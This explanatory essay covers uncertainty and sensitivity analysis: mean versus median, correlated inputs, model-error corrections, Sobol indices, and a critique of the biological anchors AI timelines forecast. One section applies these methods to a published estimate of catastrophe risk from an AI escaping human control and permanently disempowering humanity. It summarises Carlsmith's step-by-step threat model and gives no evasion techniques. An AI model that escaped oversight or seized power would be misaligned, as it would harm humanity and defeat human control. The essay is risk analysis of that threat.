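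A more recent simulation, *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026), also finds the silence unsurprising, without such an extreme range. Spahn and Teufl model planets that pass from no life to primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age", with the risk of falling back at each stage. They estimate the chance that a signal from within 500 light years would have reached us during the roughly 65 years in which we could have received one. They drew random values for eight parameters 100,000 times. The average time before life begins varied by only four orders of magnitude, from a million to 10 billion years. Even with plenty of habitable planets, the median chance of contact was below 42%, and below 6% if planets typically take about as long as Earth did to reach the Space Age.

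The overall chance of contact is the mean across all the draws, so we can't read it from these medians. If contact were nearly impossible in 60% of the draws and nearly certain in the other 40%, the median would be almost zero but the overall chance would be about 40%.

### Mean and median in Example B

The same distinction determines whether the operator in Example B should buy the precaution. The price is justified if the chance of disaster is at least 10⁻⁴. Under the log-uniform prior, the median chance is 10⁻⁵, a tenth of that threshold, but the mean is 7.2 × 10⁻⁴, about seven times the threshold.

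| If the chance of disaster is | Probability | Contribution to the expected loss | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | 1/6 | $6.5 million | 90% |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | 1/6 | $650,000 | 9% |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 2/3 | $72,000 | 1% |

The true risk has a two-thirds chance of being below 1 in 10,000, so an operator who later learned the true figure would probably find that the precaution had not been worth its $1 million price. It is still a good purchase for someone who wants to minimize average cost, because the top order of magnitude alone adds $6.5 million to the expected loss, even though its probability is only one-sixth.

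The mean of N was the wrong number to look at for the Fermi paradox, where the question was whether the galaxy is empty. A small chance of millions of civilizations raises the mean without making an empty galaxy much less likely. In Example B, the uncertain quantity is itself the probability of the event, so its mean over everything the operator considers possible is the operator's overall probability of disaster.

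### When the factors move together

All of these simulations draw each factor independently, which assumes that knowing one gives no information about the others. That assumption can affect the result as much as the ranges do.

Suppose a disaster happens only if five safeguards all fail, and the chance that each one fails is log-uniform between 0.01 and 1. If the five chances are independent, learning that one is high doesn't change our estimate of the others. But perhaps the same contractor built all five, and they are equally reliable. Each run of the simulation should then draw one value and use it for all five.

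| | Independent | Moving together |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of disaster | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mean chance of disaster | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3% |
| Probability that the chance of disaster is above 1% | 0.8% | 20% |

The median is the same in both cases, but the mean is almost 100 times higher when the factors move together. Independent draws are rarely all high at once, but when the factors share a single draw, one high value makes them all high. With Example B's stakes, the expected loss rises from $4.6 million to $430 million. Partial dependence also raises the mean. If three of the safeguards share one value and the other two share another, the mean is 0.8%, still 17 times the mean under independence.

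In *The Drake equation and correlations*, Sandberg looks for physical reasons why the Drake factors might be correlated. Life could spread from one planet to its neighbours, civilizations could colonize whole regions, and bursts of radiation could hold back life across part of a galaxy. In a simulation where life spreads between planets, the distance to the nearest civilization was sometimes less than half what it would be if the same number of civilizations were scattered at random. But he concludes that none of these processes seems to create massive correlations.

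These are links between events in different places. Our estimates of the factors can also be linked, because one mistake can affect several of them. If we have misjudged how readily matter organizes itself, our estimates for the origin of life and the evolution of intelligence may both be too high or both be too low. We won't discover that kind of dependence by studying how life spreads.

### Applying the method to AI risk

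The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, written for a contest in 2022, used the same method to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from an AI that escapes human control. It took a six-step model from a report by Carlsmith, in which every step has to happen for the catastrophe to occur. One step is that safe systems prove much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. Another is that the AI gains enough power to permanently disempower humanity.

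Forty-two people interested in the subject gave a probability for each step, assuming that human-level AI is invented and the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the pooled answers gave a risk of 18.7%. The essay then simulated 5,000 cases by picking one person's answer at random for each step. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponded to a risk of 1.6%, the essay's headline figure.

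Low answers have so much influence because high answers can't cancel them. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. The essay concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, though there are a few possible worlds where it is very high.

Even if that is right, 1.6% is not the probability of catastrophe. The essay reports that about 5% of the simulated worlds have a risk of 50% or more, and those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. The ordinary mean of the simulated risks is just under 10%. If the simulated worlds represent our uncertainty, this mean is the figure to use for a bet or for deciding how much to spend on prevention, for the same reason that the arithmetic mean is the right way to combine two advisers' estimates when one of them is right and nobody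 knows which.

The case for the geometric mean is that it is a respectable way to pool opinions, and the simulated numbers are still opinions. The essay plays down the 1.6% and argues that the whole distribution matters more than any average, because a low-risk world and a high-risk world call for different strategies. That is a good reason to find out which world we are in, but someone who has to set a budget before finding out still needs the arithmetic mean.

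The simulation also probably does not show a range of possible worlds. Suppose all 42 people had answered 50% for some step. They might think the outcome is as random as a coin toss, or that the step is either almost certain or almost impossible, with no idea which. The simulation would give the same result in both cases and show no uncertainty about that step. It measures how much people disagree, which can be very different from how uncertain each of them is.

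Dependence is a problem here too, and the essay describes its method as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". If a single fact about AI would make several steps likely together, independent draws will produce too few high-risk worlds and too low a mean.

### When the model itself is wrong

A simulation includes only the uncertainty its builders put into it. It doesn't include the chance that the theory is wrong, the model leaves out something important, or the arithmetic is wrong. When the answer is a very small probability, the chance of such an error can matter more than everything in the model.

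Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including it. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The sound case contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the overall chance of catastrophe, and the flawed case contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

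A lower figure in the report would hardly change the answer. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would produce a disastrous black hole. With that figure and the same two guesses about flaws, the answer would still be one in a million.

A 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospitals get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though such mistakes can kill. One safety argument for an earlier collider had around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of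 error.

Five years after that collider started running, two researchers found a flaw in its safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be here if the Earth had been destroyed. After correcting for this, the researchers put the risk below one in a trillion a year. An argument can therefore be flawed even though its conclusion is true, so the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument is flawed.

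The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is the hardest figure to estimate, and the answer depends heavily on it. If it is one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total falls from one in a million to two in a billion. Ord and colleagues suggest working backwards from an acceptable risk. Suppose society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider, and a disaster would kill the world's 6.5 billion people. Even if the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the collider's defenders would have to argue that the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 0.15%.

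When a risk is estimated at one in a billion, a flaw in the argument can mean that the true risk is far higher, but the true risk can be at most one in a billion lower. For moderate probabilities, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't rely on the first. If three arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. If all three rest on the same theory, that chance could be close to 1 in 1,000.

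The correction doesn't always change the decision. Suppose a consultant tells the operator in Example B that the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 million, but the consultant's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the operator is back to the original range, with its mean of about 1 in 1,400. The overall chance of disaster is then about 1 in 1.4 million. That is 73 times the consultant's figure, but the expected loss is only about $7,300, so the $1 million precaution isn't worth buying unless the chance of a flaw is above about 14%.

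## Sensitivity analysis

The operator in the last case didn't need to know exactly how likely the consultant's model was to be flawed, only whether the chance was above or below 14%. Sensitivity analysis is a way to find facts like this and so separate the uncertainties that matter to a decision from those that don't.

People often confuse sensitivity analysis with uncertainty analysis. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) defines uncertainty analysis as finding out how uncertain the output is, which a Monte Carlo simulation does. Sensitivity analysis then divides that uncertainty among the inputs. Of the 280 highly cited papers on sensitivity analysis that they reviewed, 24 contained only uncertainty analysis.

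### The procedure

1. Choose the output that matters for the decision. If a sponsor will pay only for a project that succeeds within ten years, the output is a yes or a no, not a date.
2. Give each input a range, and a distribution over that range if the method needs one.
3. Vary the inputs and record what happens to the output.
4. Rank the inputs by how much of the variation each one causes. Those at the top are candidates for more research, and those at the bottom can usually be fixed at a best guess.
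5. See whether any plausible value, or combination of values, reverses the conclusion.

Analysts differ most in how they do the third step. Some change one input at a time and hold the others at their central values. Others use global methods, which change all the inputs together.

Example A shows the difference if its growth rate is also uncertain. Suppose the available computation grows by 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude a year (roughly three to ten times), with every value in that range equally likely. The gap between the computation already tried and the computation needed is still anywhere from 0 to 10 orders of magnitude. The waiting time in years is the gap divided by the growth rate, so the central values, a gap of 5 and a growth rate of 0.75, give 6.7 years.

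Changing only the gap gives waiting times from 0 to 13.3 years, and changing only the growth rate gives 5 to 10 years. Changing both can give a longer wait, such as 20 years when the gap is 10 and the growth rate is 0.5. If the two inputs are independent, there is an 8% chance that the wait is longer than 13.3 years, and changing one input at a time misses all of those cases.

### Why one input at a time misleads

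Varying one input at a time explores a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric proof. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube, with the central case in the middle. Moving one input at a time from there reaches the centres of the faces but never the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once. Every point it reaches lies inside a sphere that touches the faces, and that sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, so at least 99.75% goes unexplored.

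The percentage can overstate the error, because unexplored space matters only if something unexpected happens there. If each input adds its own fixed effect to the output, an analyst can calculate the output at the corners from the output at the faces. But Saltelli and colleagues could confirm that the model was linear in only 7% of the papers they reviewed, and it was clearly nonlinear in 61%. A third of the papers still changed one input at a time. One attraction of this method is that its results are easy to interpret, since any change in the output must come from the input that changed.

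The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding, gives an example of inputs that interact. The model extrapolates the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. One of its forecasters expects each doubling of that length to come more easily than the last. Replacing this assumption with steady exponential growth, and changing nothing else, delayed the forecast date for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. But assuming steady growth at the faster pace of recent years, a doubling about every four months, moved the date up to 2030. Someone who had tested only the first change would have overestimated how much the forecast depends on it.

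### Sobol indices

The usual global method divides up the variance of the output, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The shares are called Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. If Y is the output and X is one of the inputs, the first-order index of X is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X] is the average output when X is fixed at some value and the other inputs vary. If that average changes a lot as X changes, X has a high index. For independent inputs, the index is also the share of the output's variance that learning the true value of X would remove, on average.

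The first-order index leaves out interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. The total index includes them:

S_T = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except X]) / Var(Y)

The fraction is the share of the variance that would disappear if someone learned the values of all the inputs except X. The remaining variance must involve X, alone or in combination with other inputs.

Most models need thousands of simulated runs to estimate these indices, but Example A is simple enough to solve exactly. The waiting time is the gap multiplied by 1/growth. The gap has a mean of 5 and a variance of 8.33, while 1/growth has a mean of 1.386 and a variance of 0.078. The variance of the waiting time has three parts:

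- The gap alone contributes 8.33 × 1.386² = 16.0.
- Growth alone contributes 5² × 0.078 = 1.95.
- The interaction contributes 8.33 × 0.078 = 0.65.

The total variance is 18.6 squared years. The gap explains about 86% of it, growth about 10%, and their interaction about 3%. The total index is about 90% for the gap and 14% for growth. Because variance is measured in squared years, these percentages exaggerate the gap's dominance. Learning the gap would cut the standard deviation from 4.3 years to about 1.6.

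Squaring matters much more when the output spans many orders of magnitude, because the variance then comes almost entirely from the largest values. Carlsmith's main estimate of brain compute multiplies the number of synapses, the firing rate and the FLOP per spike, with ranges of one, one and two orders of magnitude. Suppose all three are independent and log-uniform. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes an addition, so there are no interactions, and each input's share of the variance is proportional to the square of its width. On an ordinary scale the same inputs interact strongly:

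| Share of the variance | Logarithmic scale | Ordinary scale |
|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | 17% | 11% |
| Firing rate | 17% | 11% |
| FLOP per spike | 67% | 37% |
| Interactions | 0% | 41% |

The logarithmic column suits a reader who wants to know the order of magnitude. The ordinary scale is better for a cost that rises in proportion to the computation, because the highest values then dominate the average cost.

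### The ranking depends on the ranges

Suppose a trial run shows that the project in Example A needs at least a million times the computation already tried. The gap now lies between 6 and 10, and growth becomes the more important input by a wide margin. That is partly because the gap's range is narrower and partly because slow growth costs more time when there is further to go. Leaving the gap alone and lowering the slowest possible growth rate from 0.5 to 0.1 also reverses the ranking:

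| Range of the gap | Range of growth | Explained by the gap | Explained by growth | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | 86% | 10% | 3% |
| 6 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | 33% | 65% | 1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | 32% | 51% | 17% |

The formula for the waiting time is the same in every row. Sensitivity analysis can't rank the inputs until someone has judged how uncertain each one is, so it doesn't avoid arguments about priors. If the range for an input is too narrow, the input looks unimportant and nobody checks it. An error in that input can then invalidate the result, as an error in a single growth rate did for the biological anchors forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

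The shape of the distribution matters as well as its width. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) cites earlier work in which changing the inputs' distributions changed the order of the indices. It is therefore worth calculating the indices under several defensible distributions. An input's first place is more trustworthy if it holds under all of them.

People can also choose ranges to get the answer they want. Saltelli and colleagues report that companies facing regulation tend to exaggerate uncertainty, because doubt is a reason not to regulate, and that regulators tend to understate it. An honest analysis may show that a project could make a large profit or a large loss, which its sponsor may not want to hear. Saltelli and colleagues recommend "sensitivity auditing", which examines where the ranges came from and who benefits from them.

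### Threshold analysis

Threshold analysis finds the value of an input at which the decision would change. In Example B, that value is a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, and finding it doesn't require a prior. If an engineer could prove that the chance is below 1 in 20,000, the operator could skip the precaution without estimating the chance more closely.

Without such a proof, the operator can adopt the log-uniform prior and vary its upper bound to find when the precaution becomes worth buying. With the lower bound at 1 in 100 million, the precaution is worth buying if the upper bound is above roughly 1 in 860.

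Thresholds are also easy to miss when an analyst varies only one input at a time. Suppose the sponsor of Example A wants success within ten years. With growth at its central value of 0.75, the project misses the deadline if the gap is above 7.5. With the gap at its central value of 5, the project meets the deadline at every growth rate in the range, since even the slowest takes exactly ten years. Varying growth alone therefore hides its effect on the deadline at larger gaps. With a gap of 8, for example, the project is late whenever growth is below 0.8.

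When both inputs vary, the project misses the deadline 25% of the time. We can calculate Sobol indices for this yes-or-no output by counting meeting the deadline as 1 and missing it as 0. The gap alone now explains 56% of the variance, growth alone 11%, and the interaction 33%. Growth's total index is therefore 44%, up from 14% when the output was the waiting time. This large a change is a good reason to calculate the indices for the output that the decision depends on.

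### A recent model of AI research

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applied Sobol indices to the question of whether AI progress could keep accelerating because AI systems do more and more of the research, even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing hardware stayed fixed.

In the model, this requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double the efficiency of AI systems, meaning the work they get out of a given amount of computation. It also requires the research that AI can't yet do to shrink fast enough that human researchers don't hold up progress. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that has to exceed 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so efficiency barely passes.

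Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. These are the first-order indices:

| Input | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Growth in AI efficiency | 45% |
| Growth in research staff | 11% |
| How research work divides between short and long tasks | 2% |
| How easily some research tasks can substitute for others | 2% |
| Share of capability growth that comes from software | 1% |
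| Growth in the length of tasks AI can do | 0% |

Learning all five other inputs would remove only 24% of the variance. By subtraction, interactions between efficiency growth and those inputs account for another 31%, which gives efficiency growth a total index of 76%. AI progress never kept accelerating in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it did in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth.

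Task length can still affect the result, despite the zero in the last row. With the other inputs at their central values, the growth rate of task length would have to fall by more than two-thirds before the capability condition failed, and Tadepalli's range for it is much narrower than that.

The finding about efficiency also rests on a judgement about the range of efficiency growth. Three of the four estimates Tadepalli combined put this growth at about 2.5 to 3.2 times a year. The fourth puts it at only 9% a year, far below the simulation's range of about 1.5 to 7.5 times. At 9%, the efficiency condition would fail for every rate of staff growth in the model's range. There is a case for giving the low estimate little weight, because it counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of computation, but anyone who thinks it measures the right thing should reject the 49%.

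Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are noisy and the input ranges were chosen to span the published evidence. The analysis is more useful for showing that better measurements of efficiency growth would do the most to answer the question. Whether they are worth paying for depends on their cost and on what decisions they could change.

### Assumptions that never vary

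Analysts can calculate an index only for the inputs they vary, so anything the model leaves out can't appear in the ranking, however important it is. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computation that researchers need for experiments, which may be one of the biggest obstacles to runaway progress. It also leaves out AI systems that choose research directions better than any human.

When the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier forecasting model in December 2025, its median date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, more because of changes to the model's structure than because of new data. For example, the old model implicitly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find. Varying the inputs could not have revealed this error, because the assumption wasn't one of them.

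One of the group's forecasters then moved his own median from late 2030, the new model's median, to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. The group's later *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) also takes into account that developers have to train a new system before they benefit from better software. Including this lowers the estimated chance of a very fast jump to superintelligence.

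Dependence between inputs can be just as hard to see. Suppose that in Example A a larger gap goes with slower growth, because algorithms improve more slowly on a problem that is harder than expected. In the extreme case, growth falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 as the gap rises from 0 to 10. Each input has the same range and distribution as before, but the chance of waiting more than 13.3 years rises from 8% to 20%. The Sobol indices also can no longer be read as shares of the variance, because learning either input now reveals the other, so both have a first-order index of 100%.

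Tadepalli drew the inputs independently because they came from unrelated data sources, but the quantities themselves may still be related. If efficiency grows faster when companies hire more researchers, high values of both should often occur together, and their ratio would vary less than it does in the simulation. The AI Futures Project linked its inputs for how quickly AI improves at coding and at choosing research directions, which is more realistic but requires another judgement.

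### How plausible is the value that changes the answer?

A range of outputs or a threshold is of little use without some idea of how likely the relevant values are. In Example A, "between 0 and 20 years" is correct, but if the inputs are independent, the chance of waiting longer than 18 years is only about 1 in 180. A reader who sees only the range may plan for that unlikely case. Saltelli and colleagues found that medical papers often use tornado plots, bar charts that show how far the output moves when each input changes by a fixed amount. A long bar may come from an implausible input value.

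In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR varied each input of an eight-parameter model while drawing the others at random, and recorded the median date at which AI would do 99% of AI research and development. The date depended most on how quickly further software improvements get harder to find and how much more capable AI has to become to automate more of the work. The division of research between labour and computation made little difference, since both were growing fast.

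The second of these inputs ranges from 1.5 to 4.2, and the median date reaches 2036 only if the input is above 3.6. At that value, AI would have to become 37 times as efficient for the automated share of research to rise from 50% to 73%. METR gave the input a triangular distribution. If its peak is in the middle of the range, there is about a 10% chance that the true value is above 3.6.

But this does not mean there is a 10% chance that 99% automation comes after 2036. The threshold applies to the median date, so about half of the simulated dates fall after 2036 when the input is exactly 3.6, and some still do when it is lower.

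## Algorithmic efficiency and the biological anchors forecast

Growth in algorithmic efficiency is easy to enter into a model as a single number but very hard to measure. The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s now looks about twenty years too late, and the usual explanation is that it underestimated this growth.

### Measuring efficiency on one task

Measuring algorithmic efficiency requires a fixed level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the score of AlexNet, a 2012 neural network whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of a standard set of photographs. They trained later networks to the same score and counted the operations required. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months, or grown by a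 factor of about 1.7 a year.

Even on one well-defined task, the estimated saving in computation depends on details of how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its developers had stopped there, the estimated saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the later networks' learning rates fall more smoothly during training, which often made a network look two to four times as efficient but hardly affected its final score.

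### Why later estimates disagree

Most later work is about language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of past systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put systems on a common scale of capability and then estimated how fast the computation behind each level was falling. Scher, and separately Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, published further estimates in 2025. Epoch AI collected all of these, and the author of that survey added a personal guess:

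| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 times | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 (95%) |
| Scher | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI's author | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The simplest way to estimate efficiency growth is to fit a line to the training compute used over time by systems within a narrow band of capability. A band often contains only a handful of systems, so the line can be implausibly steep. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

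Statistical models use more of the data but need stronger assumptions, commonly that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times too fast.

Another problem is deciding which computation to count. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took only 3% of the computation. But that 3% leaves out the computation used to train the larger model, so some of the apparent improvement in software comes from computation that someone else had already done.

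The size of the training run also matters. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed the main improvements of the past decade from a small language model to see how much each had contributed. The improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the older network that dominated language modelling before 2017. Adding published estimates for improvements they didn't test brought the total to about 76, far below the 22,000 that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

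Most of the gap closes if some improvements work better at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of the transformer over the LSTM, the design it replaced, grows with training compute. Extrapolating to the largest typical training runs of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, or a factor of about 2.1 a year. The switch to transformers accounted for 72% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* had put its share at about 20%. According to Epoch AI, though, the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale of the extrapolated estimate.

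If some gains depend on scale, the growth rate also depends on what you compare new systems with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who keeps using the same modern design and only makes the training runs bigger. This developer's algorithms improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stay twice as efficient as a standard transformer.

This matters for forecasting because most models multiply growth in physical computation by growth in algorithmic efficiency, as if the two were independent. A shortage of chips or electricity that slowed growth in computation might also slow growth in efficiency. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks the effect on AI companies' own figures is small, because they probably compare new methods with ones only a few months old. It is a bigger problem for estimates that go back to 2012.

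Much of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of model design and public dataset from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they give another 44-fold gain, this time over six years, or 1.9 times a year. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may help large models less than small ones, and that they tested only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

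The low estimates mostly come from small, controlled experiments and the high ones from comparisons of large commercial systems, so they partly measure different things. Someone forecasting the largest training runs should give more weight to the comparisons, even though their data are worse.

### How the 2020 forecast worked

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report tried to predict when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It compared the computation needed to train such a system with the computation somebody could afford each year.

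For the requirement, Cotra used several comparisons with biology, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | What it is based on | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does while a person grows up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network that runs on about as much computation as a brain and can learn from tasks lasting seconds | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with longer tasks | 30% |
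| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks lasting up to years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since brains first evolved | 10% |

The other 10% covered the possibility that all of these were too low.

The lifetime anchor is the smallest. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor is the largest, at more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP, though the quoted figures vary. Christiano's critic used 10⁴³, and Scott Alexander's review of the forecast uses 10⁴⁵.

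On the supply side, Cotra started from the largest training run of 2020, which used about 10²³ FLOP, and projected how much developers would spend, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how efficient algorithms would become. For algorithms, she relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's estimate that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Christiano's reading of an older study of six other fields gave doubling times of 13 to 36 months. She slowed the rate to about 30% a year, a doubling every 32 months, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test like AlexNet's but had no such target for transformative AI. She also wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and that many readers would want to change the assumption.

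The forecast compares the computation affordable by a given year with each anchor to estimate the chance that it is enough. The median date was in the early 2050s.

### What happened to growth

In February 2026 Alexander went back to the forecast on his blog, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* His figures come from a report card that John Crox published in 2025 on a later version of the model by Davidson, with growth rates from Epoch AI:

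| Yearly growth | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest training runs | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 is the expected total divided by 1.3. With that figure, algorithms explain about three quarters of the shortfall in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. The number 3.6 appears for two different quantities, which is a little suspicious. If that is a slip, and Cotra and Davidson actually expected physical computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, algorithms would explain practically all of the shortfall.

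Alexander puts human-level AI about twelve orders of magnitude beyond the systems of 2020. As in Example A, the wait is this distance divided by the orders of magnitude that growth covers each year. Growth of 3.6 times a year covers 0.556 orders of magnitude, which gives a wait of 21.6 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year covers 1.03, which gives 11.7 years.

We can split up that difference of ten years:

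| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 3.6 times | 21.6 |
| With Hernandez and Brown's rate for algorithms, not slowed down | 4.7 times | 18 |
| With the measured rate for algorithms | 8.3 times | 13 |
| With the measured rate for physical computation too | 10.7 times | 11.7 |

Cotra's decision to slow the rate therefore added about four years to her forecast's error. Even if she had used Hernandez and Brown's rate unchanged, her forecast would have been off by about five years because of algorithms alone.

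This calculation shows how sensitive the date is, but it doesn't reproduce the forecast. Starting from 2020, 21.6 years leads to 2042, more than ten years before Cotra's median. Covering twelve orders of magnitude by 2053 requires effective compute to grow only 2.3 times a year on average. This average is lower partly because Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly once training runs took up a noticeable share of the economy. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's full model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

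The corrected forecast still relies on a point estimate, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* has the same central estimate, but its 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. If physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year, the forecast is 16 years at the low end of that interval and 5 years at the high end. It is just under 8 years if algorithms give a tenfold yearly gain, as Epoch AI's author guesses.

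### What went wrong

Alexander thinks the forecast got nearly everything right except one parameter, the rate of algorithmic progress. Progress in AI since 2020 has come largely from more computation, as Cotra assumed. The choice of anchors hardly matters, because removing all of them except the human brain with tasks of hours to days barely changes the forecast date. He attributes the error to the task Hernandez and Brown measured, which was classifying photographs. Researchers had already found many of the easy improvements for that task by 2012, so efficiency grew more slowly there than it did for the most advanced AI. The measurements suggest that efficiency grows at different rates on different tasks, but scale and data could explain a good part of the gap.

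He also says that the choice between tasks of seconds, weeks and years makes little difference over twelve orders of magnitude. This is hard to accept, because a year has about 30 million seconds. If the training requirement rises in proportion to the length of the task, going from one second to one year adds 7.5 orders of magnitude. Covering that takes 13 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 7 years at 10.7-fold, so the requirement still matters, even though growth rates matter a great deal.

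Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, rejected the whole method at the time. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected some new approach to AI to make them irrelevant. He also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so the date should be earlier either way. People who share his view object especially to averaging the anchors, which can't help if nobody has reason to think any of them is connected to the answer. The evolution anchor, for example, is an estimate of computation done almost entirely by nematode worms.

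Comparing the anchors with a much simpler method partly supports this criticism. A log-uniform prior from the lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP to the 10⁴³ that Christiano's critic gives for evolution has a median of about 10³³·⁵. Alexander's twelve orders of magnitude lead to 10³⁵. At 10.7-fold annual growth, that difference takes about a year and a half to cover. So the detailed work on what lies between the two extremes did little to change the middle of the range, though the extremes also came from biology.

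In 2024 developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Some of Yudkowsky's supporters count this as the kind of new approach he expected, while Alexander thinks the change was too small. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A one-off gain of that size is only one of the twelve orders of magnitude, which supports Alexander. But the switch would matter much more if it also raised the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about that time on three of its four measures. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

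Marius Hobbhahn, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that the model was bound to be overconfident because it used a distribution for the requirement but fixed values for key growth rates. This is right, and it helps explain why the forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many people now consider most likely. The blogger nostalgebraist had already made a similar complaint, that the model had many parts but depended on one or two numbers, and that Cotra had spent her time on the others.

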